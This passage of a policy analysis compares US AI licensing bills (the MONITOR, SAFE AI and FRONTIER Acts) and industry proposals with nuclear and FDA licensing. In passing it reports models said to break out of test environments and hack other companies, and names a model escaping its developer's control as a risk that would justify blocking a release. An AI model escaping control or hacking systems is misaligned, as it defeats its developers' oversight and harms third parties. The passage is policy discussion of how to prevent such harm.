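The politics do not divide simply by party. Sanders attended a September conference on AI alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Possible 2028 presidential candidates had also begun to publish AI plans. Newsom, who vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, signed an order in September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Sanders said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

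## The MONITOR Act: a license to release, and the two bills it competes with

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. The bill would require developers of advanced AI models to get government approval before releasing them. Officials would review the finished model, whereas under the Ban Superintelligence Act they would review a training plan.

The bill competes with the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act a day earlier, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had also revised her FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department,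 set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but only the MONITOR Act would make developers wait for approval.

### Approval under the MONITOR Act

In September, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and said that a law should require them at every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). He worried that developers were losing control of groups of AI agents, and that Congress would repeat its mistake with social media. By December, he also wanted the government to approve models. His office's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, presented the bill as part of a "major AI safety package".

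Under the bill, independent verification organizations (private bodies that the government authorizes to audit or test AI) would evaluate the models, and the government would decide whether to approve the models. The new regulator would not need to build a large laboratory, but its officials would still need to be able to tell a good test from a bad one. For example, if a verifier reports that a model failed to write a working cyberattack in 50 attempts, an official has to judge whether 50 attempts were enough and whether a skilled attacker would have written better prompts.

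Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That fairly describes the case of GPT-5.6, but a statute would apply to every developer above the same threshold.

Hashim and colleagues do not give the bill's size threshold, its deadline for a decision or its rule on internal use, and the bill's effects depend heavily on all three. If a company finishes a new model every four months, a 30-day review would delay each model by a month, while a review of more than 120 days would still be going on when the next model was ready. If the license covers only release, the company could keep using the model internally during the review. Updates could be a bigger problem, because if approval covers only one exact version of a model, a developer that finds a way around the model's safeguards might have to leave the flaw in place while it waits for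 permission to release the fix.

### The SAFE AI Act: government evaluators and limits on growth

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Its sponsors had published an outline on November 19. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Under the outline, companies would have to adopt safety frameworks (written plans for managing severe risks) and report incidents, and would face civil penalties for violations. Maloy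 said developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

This might work like a license, though it isn't one in the narrow sense because a developer would not have to apply for permission. If the tests must come before deployment and government employees must carry them out, a company can't deploy until the evaluators finish.

Hashim and colleagues think the most important part of the draft is its treatment of "pacing" and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

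Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, but they would not restrict progress from better algorithms. If a company is allowed to double its training compute each year and its algorithms also become twice as efficient, its effective compute could quadruple annually.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability might matter even for a model that had passed every test, because a company could otherwise argue in court that it had done all the government asked.

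The bill's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it on July 1, 2027, they would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but would have to rely on what companies and other agencies had found until the evaluators were in place. Some delay is reasonable, because CAISI has to hire people and write the standards. If incident reporting is also delayed, it's less clear why companies should have 18 months to start, since several states' laws already require them to report incidents.

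### The FRONTIER Act: licensing the auditors

Trahan's bill began as a joint effort with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. They introduced the first version on July 23 with four other members, two from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version sorted developers into three groups, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

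| Group | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports and report incidents |
| Large developer | Also has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish a safety framework, register and undergo an independent audit every year |
| Very large developer | Also meets higher limits of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending | Retain a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment |

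The top group contained about five companies. Sorting developers by spending protects small firms, but a small firm can train a powerful model. If 10^24 operations cost about $1.7 million, as estimated for the Center for AI Policy's bill, 10^26 cost about $170 million. At that rate, a new company could spend about $870 million to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and only have to file reports, as long as its other spending was low.

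The July bill would license auditors, called verification organizations, rather than developers. An under secretary would issue the licenses and oversee the organizations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when deploying it, but would not need approval for the report. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A company at the $5 billion revenue threshold takes in about $13.7 million a day, so the largest fine for a single violation would be roughly 7 percent of its daily revenue for each day the violation lasted.

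Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that the technology changes too fast for Congress to write perfect, fixed rules. Fathom preferred competing verifiers who could keep improving their methods. Competition could also let developers seek out a lenient verifier. The power to revoke a verifier's license would help if officials noticed the leniency before a dangerous model was released.

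The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the draft from which the bill grew, said that CAISI would decide how much risk is acceptable, together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. Verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year, and if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court.

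According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It therefore falls short of what Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate for in September. Without such standards, two honest verifiers could disagree about whether the same model was safe enough, and neither would be wrong under the law.

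### One finished model under the three bills

Suppose a company with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in recent AI spending finishes a model on March 1. The model has 1 trillion parameters and the company trained it on 50 trillion tokens, so training took

6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 operations.

The company wants its staff to start using the model on March 10 and plans to release it to the public on April 1. Tests show that it can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations, though it fails more often than it succeeds. The testers disagree about how much it would help a real attacker.

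Once the SAFE AI Act is fully in force, the government could stop the model before March 10. Government evaluators would test the model first, and if it failed the federal standards, neither the staff nor the public could use it. If it passed, the Secretary of Commerce could still block the release. If the Secretary did nothing, the company could go ahead on April 1. During the first 18 months, however, the government would mostly have to rely on the emergency power. Jacobs said that power is meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and evidence this mixed might not be enough.

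Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not release the model on April 1 unless officials had approved it. The release would be blocked if they refused or were still undecided. If the testers disagreed, the company would have to wait until somebody resolved the disagreement.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would probably release the model on time. The July version would require the company to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and its verifier would already be following the model. But the company could publish its transparency report on April 1 and release the model the same day. To stop the release, the government would have to use its blocking power, which is hard to justify when the experts disagree.

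If the tests had clearly shown that the model could black out a city, officials would have good grounds to stop it under any of the three bills. The choice between them matters most when test results are unclear, which is likely to happen often while the tests are still immature. In those cases, the MONITOR Act gives the most protection against dangerous models, but it would also delay the largest number of harmless ones.

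### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), identifies the blueprint's most important requirements as evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that can be compared, third-party audits and a "procurement gate". Presumably this means that the federal government would buy only from developers that met the requirements. If so, it is a much weaker sanction than a license, because a company that failed could still sell to everyone else.

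The institute's main objection was that these requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. It argued that the blueprint reads like a list of duties, but that some of them can't begin until others are complete. This problem would be worse under the MONITOR Act. If the tests aren't ready, a government buyer can wait or choose another supplier, but a licensing agency has to either hold back every new model or approve models using poor tests.

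In October, Politico obtained and reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals it had been advocating since June.

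The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers for a different purpose. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of that size, and uses the term to set out what developers must manage and report. Anthropic's draft would use the numbers to limit what the government can do, and would require the risk to be imminent. Suppose evaluators think there is a 5 percent chance that someone will use a model to start a deadly epidemic within two years. That risk is surely material but would be hard to call imminent, so under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department might have to let the release go ahead.

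Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they already were. The second claim depends on whether the new test would replace the government's existing powers, such as export controls, or add to them. If it added to them, officials would have one more way to stop a model. Hashim's claim that the draft suited Anthropic's business is better supported. The company had lost two models to an export order in June, and a high bar for blocking would protect it from another. A high bar can still be justified, because a vague power is easy to abuse, but one based on imminence is badly suited to risks that build up slowly.

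The draft's evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule would prevent the crudest kind of bribery, but an evaluator could still favor a lab in the hope of being hired again. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment, so a risk found in the first week of a two-month assessment could go unreported for almost two months.

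In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposed a general pause. Like the SAFE AI Act, his proposals would cover unreleased models. But developers would not need a permit to train, so officials would have to learn about a risky run early enough to stop it.

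David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The charge is stronger against the outside tests and resident evaluators, which large companies can pay for more easily than small ones can. It is weaker against the 60-to-90-day wait, which would fall mainly on whoever had just built a much stronger model, often Anthropic or one of its largest rivals.

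At the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also called for standards to keep people in control as superintelligence approaches. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This resembles a license that a developer must renew as its models improve, but labs would agree to the limits voluntarily, so a lab that refused to sign would not be breaking any law.

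### State laws and the new Congress

For most of 2026, a federal AI law seemed possible only if it overrode state laws. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also have overridden state laws, and Anthropic's would have overridden some of them. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable.

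Federal approval might therefore not be enough to release a model. California or New York could pass its own licensing law, and a model approved by the Commerce Department could still be illegal to release there. Jacobs regards the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling". Obernolte, by contrast, promoted the original FRONTIER Act partly to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, although the two are still talking. That leaves Maloy, who backs the SAFE AI Act, as the only Republican supporting any of the three bills.

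Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce the MONITOR Act in January 2027, when Democrats will control Congress. Democratic control should make it easier to get a hearing, but it won't be enough to pass a license to release over the president's objection.

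## Nuclear plant licenses and drug approvals as models

The Ban Superintelligence Act and the MONITOR Act resemble systems that the United States has run for decades. Most companies with a nuclear plant needed separate permissions to build and operate it. A drug company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it based on trials in people. In 2023, Graham recommended the nuclear model to the Senate, and Marcus recommended the drug model. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also called for an approval process like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

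### Building and operating a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed 98 percent of operating U.S. nuclear plants in two steps, according to Third Way, a think tank. In the first step, a company applies for a construction permit, and the NRC asks for a preliminary safety analysis of the design, a report on environmental effects, and antitrust and financial information.

The agency's staff then study the site's earthquake risk and surrounding population, the company's technical qualifications and emergency plans, and how the plant would respond to hypothetical accidents, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, gives separate advice. The law also requires a public hearing before the NRC issues the permit.

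The permit only lets the company build the plant. To run it, the company needs an operating license. Its application must include a final safety analysis covering the finished design and the procedures for operation and emergencies. Members of the public whose interests the license might affect can ask for another hearing.

Investors dislike this arrangement because a company could spend billions of dollars on a plant and then fail to get permission to operate it. To make the process more predictable, the NRC created a combined license in 1989. The applicant lists in advance the inspections and tests it will carry out and the result each must produce. Once the company has built the plant, the NRC checks that it has met those criteria and then authorizes operation. At that stage, opponents can get a hearing only by showing that the company has missed a criterion or will miss one.

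The legal standard is "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which the NRC takes to mean reasonable assurance, not the absence of all risk. The commission must make that finding before the plant operates, so a company cannot get approval merely because nobody has proved its reactor dangerous. The NRC also stations full-time resident inspectors at operating plants, where they can watch the operators, check equipment and read the plant's records.

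### Review times, costs and the 2025 order

The first two reactors to run under a combined license are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Their owners applied for the license in 2008 and received it in 2012, and the reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Construction took almost three times as long as the review and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

Getting approval can be expensive even if a company never builds anything. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million developing its design and preparing its certification application. The NRC's technical review took about three and a half years, and certification followed in early 2023. Later that year, NuScale and its first customer dropped their planned plant after its expected cost rose sharply.

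In May 2025 President Trump blamed the NRC for the shortage of new plants. According to his executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation. Trump argued that the commission charges applicants by the hour, takes too long and guards against remote risks while ignoring harms such as air pollution from other sources of energy.

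The comparison shows that nuclear construction collapsed, but not how much of the collapse the NRC caused. About 100 plants began the licensing process but never completed it, according to an older NRC brochure, which attributes this only to "various reasons". In the 1970s, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and Vogtle went far over budget after it had its license.

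Trump ordered the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and on continued operation of an existing one within a year. If the commission misses a deadline, a cap limits the hourly fees it can collect, but the applicant still has no right to build. This is a useful idea for AI licensing because Congress can give an agency a financial reason to decide on time without letting unexamined models through.

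By March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 finished or planned rule changes. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described a 553-page proposal published that July as possibly the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. Another rule aims to finish most hearings on contested applications in about a year and the simplest in six months. These hearings often used to take several years, according to an agency press release carried by Newsroom America as *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

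Reviews have become faster. In September 2026 the commission approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after 14 months (Newsroom America, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). In November it approved a four-reactor plant in Texas on an 18-month schedule (Newsroom America, *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026).

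Both projects still need operating licenses, and Clinch River had held an early site permit since 2019, so neither figure covers the whole process. Nobody can yet tell whether the faster reviews are as thorough, because neither plant has been built.

### Testing and approving a drug

A company that wants to test a new drug on people first studies it in the laboratory and in animals. It then files an investigational new drug application with the FDA and may begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency puts the trial on hold.

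Human trials of a drug can start unless the FDA blocks them, but selling the drug requires a license. The difference is sensible because a first trial exposes only a few volunteers, who have agreed to take part, while millions of people might take the drug once it is on sale. The FDA can save its full review for the decision to allow sales.

The trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, the company gives the drug to perhaps 20 to 80 people to learn about side effects and safe doses. In phase 2, it gives the drug to up to a few hundred patients to test whether it seems to work. In phase 3, several hundred to about 3,000 patients take the drug, and researchers normally compare them with others who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. A bad result in any phase can end the project before many people are at risk.

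The company then applies to sell the drug. Federal law requires "substantial evidence" that it works, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Traditionally the FDA has wanted two such studies. Before the trials, the company and the agency agree on which outcomes to measure, called end points. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), some end points are stand-ins that can be measured sooner, such as a shrinking tumor in place of long-term remission.

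*Certified Safe* notes that FDA reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide whether to approve a drug. They weigh its benefits against its side effects, so they may approve a fairly dangerous cancer drug and reject a headache pill with the same risks. If they miss the deadline, the company still has to wait for their decision.

Drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of the FDA's reviews since 1992, and the fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. The AI Now Institute accepts that the fees give the FDA enough money for its reviews. But the agency also has to submit its budgets regularly to the companies, which gives them some leverage over the agency.

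The FDA continues to watch a drug after approval, because even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000. The chance that a trial of 3,000 people includes no such case is

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 = 0.74

or 74 percent. Doctors, insurers and companies therefore send the agency reports of suspected harm, and its staff also search electronic health records for patterns. AI Now Institute found that the FDA is much less effective at this stage than before approval, when a company that wants to sell its drug has every reason to cooperate.

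### The same stages in an AI company

| What the AI developer does | Nuclear counterpart | Drug counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a training run | Application for a construction permit | Laboratory and animal studies | Nobody can calculate the finished model's abilities from the plan |
| Trains the model | Construction | Making the drug for trials | The model may become dangerous before it is finished |
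| Tests the model and uses it internally | Inspections and tests before loading fuel | The three trial phases | Experts have not agreed which tests are enough |
| Releases it | Operating license | Approval for sale | Users find new purposes, and may copy the model if its weights are public |
| Monitors and updates it | Resident inspectors | Reports of side effects | The developer may change the model every few weeks |

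Before a reactor is built, nuclear engineers understand its physics well enough to calculate what would happen if a cooling pump failed, so a safety analysis can support a decision to build. AI developers can forecast a model's error rate, but they cannot reliably forecast whether the model will be able to break into a power station's computers.

Experts disagree about whether every dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size. The NRC assumes it does, and in the 2025 order Trump told the agency to reconsider. Both sides can still measure the dose, but officials have no comparable unit for the danger from an AI model. Training compute is the closest substitute, and it measures the effort put into a model better than the risk it poses.

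The comparison between construction and training also fails because an unfinished reactor contains no fuel and cannot melt down, while a model halfway through training may already be worth stealing or able to attack other computers. In that respect, training is more like running a reactor at low power than building one. A permit that covers the whole run, with no further checks, would let training continue unchecked after the model becomes dangerous.

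Reactors also stay in one place, so the NRC can count the people who live nearby, review an evacuation plan and send an inspector to the same site every day. A regulator could do something similar at a data center during training, but a company can run the finished model in several countries at once. If someone steals the weights, inspectors may not know where the model is running.

Drugs are easier to move than reactors, but they are still physical goods. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, and they retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. Seizing a bottle kept anyone from drinking it, but seizing one copy of a published AI model would not stop people from using the other copies.

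A drug company asks for approval to treat a particular condition at a particular dose. Doctors can prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the original claim gives the FDA something definite to test. The developer of a general-purpose model often makes no such claim, so officials would have trouble choosing an end point. They could set one for a specific danger, such as how much the model helps a novice make a virus. Setting one for the model's benefits is much harder, because people use it for tasks as varied as writing software, studying for exams and asking for medical advice.

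Drug trials also work because the volunteers are reasonably similar to later patients. If 1 percent of volunteers develop a rash, about 1 percent of patients probably will too. Failure rates in AI testing are a weaker guide to later use, because some users are attackers who search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Even if only one of the 10,000 prompts a developer tries gets past the safeguards, anyone can use that prompt repeatedly once somebody posts it online.

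Speed is a further problem. *Certified Safe* reports that from 2017 to 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew more than fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, the largest training runs would grow by a factor of

4^(18/12) = 8

during one 18-month nuclear review, and by a factor of about three during a 10-month drug review. A regulator that kept to either schedule would be deciding on models that the developer had already replaced.

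### What researchers think would have to exist first

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the drug comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under what they call approval regulation, a company must carry out a minimum set of experiments, and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI poorly.

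They give four main reasons. The product is hard to define, since the same model can appear in hundreds of applications. The possible harms are so uncertain that nobody can list them all or assign them sensible probabilities. The risks may also spread from one system or user to others. Finally, many companies and people build, adapt and use a model, so no single applicant controls the outcome.

The FDA's method of weighing benefits against harms is hard to apply to frontier AI because the benefits and harms can fall on different people. A patient who takes a cancer drug usually gets both. If a chatbot helps a million people with their work and one person with a biological attack, the people who benefit are not the ones who bear the risk. Officials would have to make a political judgment about strangers' safety, which a clinical trial could not settle.

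Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation. They think better methods of evaluating and testing models would remove some of the obstacles, and that governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation in the meantime. This argument for waiting assumes that nothing irreversible will happen before the tests improve. A company that does not need approval also has less reason to pay for better tests.

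The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. It argues that FDA-style review works best for a finished application with a known purpose, such as a hiring tool. For the general-purpose model underneath, it calls identifying every possible harm in advance "potentially intractable". It suggests borrowing from financial regulation, where officials plan for crises that could spread from one bank to the whole system. It takes no position on whether the country needs a new agency.

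The AI Now Institute considers clear documentation of general-purpose models, including their training data, the minimum starting point. Without it, a regulator examining a hiring tool would not know what the tool was built on. Officials would also need ways to measure whether AI systems deliver the benefits their makers promise, and a legal definition of the market. The institute asks, for example, whether a retailer such as Walmart becomes an AI company when it develops a system for its own use.

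A regulator would also need control over a step that companies cannot avoid. Drug companies cannot market a drug without FDA approval, and doctors and insurers can reject a drug even after it is approved. No similar group of professionals screens AI products for customers. The institute adds that the people affected are often not the customers. For example, when an employer chooses a hiring system, its mistakes affect the applicants.

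The institute's doubts about general-purpose models, like those of Guha and colleagues, matter less if Congress names a few catastrophic harms to test for, as Romney and his colleagues did, but an agency would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to list.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more hopeful in *Safe before sale* (2023). It saw lessons for AI in how the FDA follows a product from before its design is complete until after it is on sale. This continuous oversight may be more useful for AI than the final approval decision, because a reviewer who first sees a model a month before release has to rely on whatever the developer chose to record.

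*Certified Safe* is the most optimistic of these works. It argues that every company already takes frontier models through the same broad stages, and that only a few models would need review. But it also says that, to work, the system urgently needs better evaluations, a definition of when a model is ready for deployment, and better ways to track and detect large uses of computing power. It warns that a company might report false test results, or win approval for one model and then deploy another. The FDA faces fraud too, but it can buy a pill from a pharmacy and analyze it. An AI regulator would need a secure way to confirm which model was answering users.

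### What approval prevents and what it costs

The modern FDA grew out of disasters. The company S.E. Massengill tested the flavor, appearance and fragrance of its drug Elixir Sulfanilamide, but not its toxicity. The drug contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

That law still let a company sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. When a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which kept the deadline from passing. About 10,000 children were born with severe defects abroad, where thalidomide was on sale. *Certified Safe* puts the number in the United States at 17. Some of those cases came from samples that the company had given to doctors for testing.

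In 1962 Congress required companies to show that a drug is effective as well as safe, and to wait for approval before selling it. It also tightened the rules on trials, which limited how freely companies could hand out experimental drugs. An AI law that covered only public release would leave a similar gap, since developers could still run trials with selected customers.

Approval requirements can also do harm. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little sign that the remaining ones worked better. Other researchers have disputed how much of the decline the law caused. If the law caused even part of it, some patients died waiting for treatments that a looser system would have allowed.

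Hinton said that getting a drug through the FDA costs around a billion dollars and that AI should face at least the same requirement, according to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company that had spent $10 billion on AI development could afford that. For a startup training a model with 10^26 operations at the earlier estimate of $170 million, approval would cost about six times as much as training. AI Now Institute, a critic of the large companies, also considers the FDA a clear example of regulation that reduces competition.

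Approval does not guarantee safety either. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 because a trial had found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then, roughly 20 million Americans had taken it. *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths on US commercial flights between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, whose design the Federal Aviation Administration had certified, crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019.

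The evidence on nuclear power is harder to interpret. Licensing did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when part of a reactor's core melted, but the thick containment building that the rules required kept most of the radiation inside. American reactors have not had a comparable accident since, though few new reactors have been built. Strict licensing can produce an excellent safety record partly by discouraging construction.

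AI Now Institute says another benefit of drug approval is that companies learned much more about how drugs work because they had to produce evidence to sell them. The same requirement might improve AI testing, but only if the regulator asks for useful evidence, because companies have an incentive to do well even on a poor test.

### What the AI proposals borrowed and left out

The idea of two permissions is the clearest borrowing from nuclear law. The Center for AI Policy's model bill has separate permits for training and deployment, and the Ban Superintelligence Act requires a charter before training and final approval before release. Neither includes anything quite like nuclear law's combined license, under which a company knows before it starts which results will let it finish. *Certified Safe* comes closest. It proposes that the regulator and the developer write the requirements and plan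 the experiments during training, and that the developer run the experiments afterward.

The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, explicitly modeled on federal oversight of nuclear plants and large banks. It would also sort models by hazard, as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. Agencies would have only six months to publish the levels, though researchers have been arguing about them since 2023.

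A rule that the NRC finalized in October 2026 might also be worth copying. It lets companies support an application with test data from government demonstration reactors if they identify any differences that could affect safety, such as those in design, site and hazards (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). An AI developer could similarly submit government tests of an earlier model and explain what it had changed. This would save time on minor updates, but it would be risky for a model with new abilities.

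Most proposals followed the FDA in requiring a wait before release and reports of harm afterward. Romney's bill also had something like a control group, since it compared what a person could do with a model's help and without it. The MONITOR Act departs from drug law by giving the evaluations to independent verification organizations, whereas drug companies run or pay for their own trials and FDA staff check the work.

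Most of the proposals, with Marcus's as the main exception, left out drug approval's requirement to show that the product works. One practical reason to omit it is that few people want a federal agency to decide whether a chatbot writes well enough to be sold. But a regulator that considers only danger has no reason to accept any risk, and could refuse a model that would help many more people than it harmed. The Center for AI Policy's proposal tells the regulator to weigh the benefits of open collaboration, but those are only a small part of the good a model could do.

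Staged trials are also largely missing. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested restricted release and close monitoring for uncertain cases, and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 resembled an early trial phase. None of the three main bills of December 2026 is built around releasing a model to 100 users, then 10,000, then everyone, with a decision at each step. Such a sequence, like Marcus's 2023 focus on the number of users, would catch common failures early but do little about a model being stolen or escaping.

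The AI proposals also have no obvious counterpart to public hearings. Before approving the reactor at Clinch River, the NRC held a hearing in nearby Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It is fairly clear that people who live near a reactor should be able to speak about it, but a frontier model has no comparable local community. Congress would have to decide who may contest a model's license, and whether they may see test results that could also help an attacker.

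## Licensing the developer, the model or the computing power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a plant, the FDA approves a drug, and bank regulators charter a company. An AI license could similarly cover the data center, the model, or the company that develops the model. The choice determines how often somebody has to apply, what officials inspect, and what they miss.

| License for | Who applies | How often | What officials inspect | What escapes |
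|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The company | Once, with renewals | Security, staff vetting, testing procedures and internal use | Companies too small for the rules to cover |
| The model | Its developer | For each new model, and perhaps each large update | Training plans, test results and safeguards | Models below the threshold, and changes after approval |
| The computing power | The data center's operator | For each site, with renewals | Physical security, cybersecurity and customer records | Small runs, foreign data centers and copies of a model running elsewhere |

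### Microsoft's two licenses

On May 25, 2023, nine days after Altman first proposed a license to the Senate, Microsoft endorsed the idea and proposed a second license. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) divides AI into layers, with applications at the top, "highly capable" models below them, and the data centers that run those models at the bottom. Microsoft wanted licenses for both the models and the data centers. It thought existing laws were mostly enough for applications, such as a bank's lending software.

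To get a license for a model, a developer would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the model's risks and have its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. There would be several checkpoints, and monitoring would continue after release. The data center's operator would need a separate license, which would depend on cybersecurity, physical security, safety systems and perhaps compliance with export controls. A developer could rent from any licensed operator or qualify to run its own data center.

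The data center license would help enforce the model license, because a developer without permission would struggle to find anywhere to train. Microsoft borrowed the idea from "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. It suggested that operators report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. It also wanted AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to run only in licensed data centers, so that the operator could step in if the application's own controls failed.

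Microsoft acknowledged that people can easily move a model's weights across borders, and that running a model takes less specialized equipment than training one. A data center license is therefore a stronger control on training than on use. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in such a license. It had already built a supercomputer in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI, with more than 10,000 advanced chips, and could have met the requirements more easily than a small cloud company.

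Microsoft proposed using training compute to decide which models needed a license, but only until governments could define dangerous capabilities. It expected to make the change "in short order". More than three years later, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act and the FRONTIER Act still rely on compute. The FRONTIER Act also uses a company's revenue and spending.

### How well compute still tracks capability

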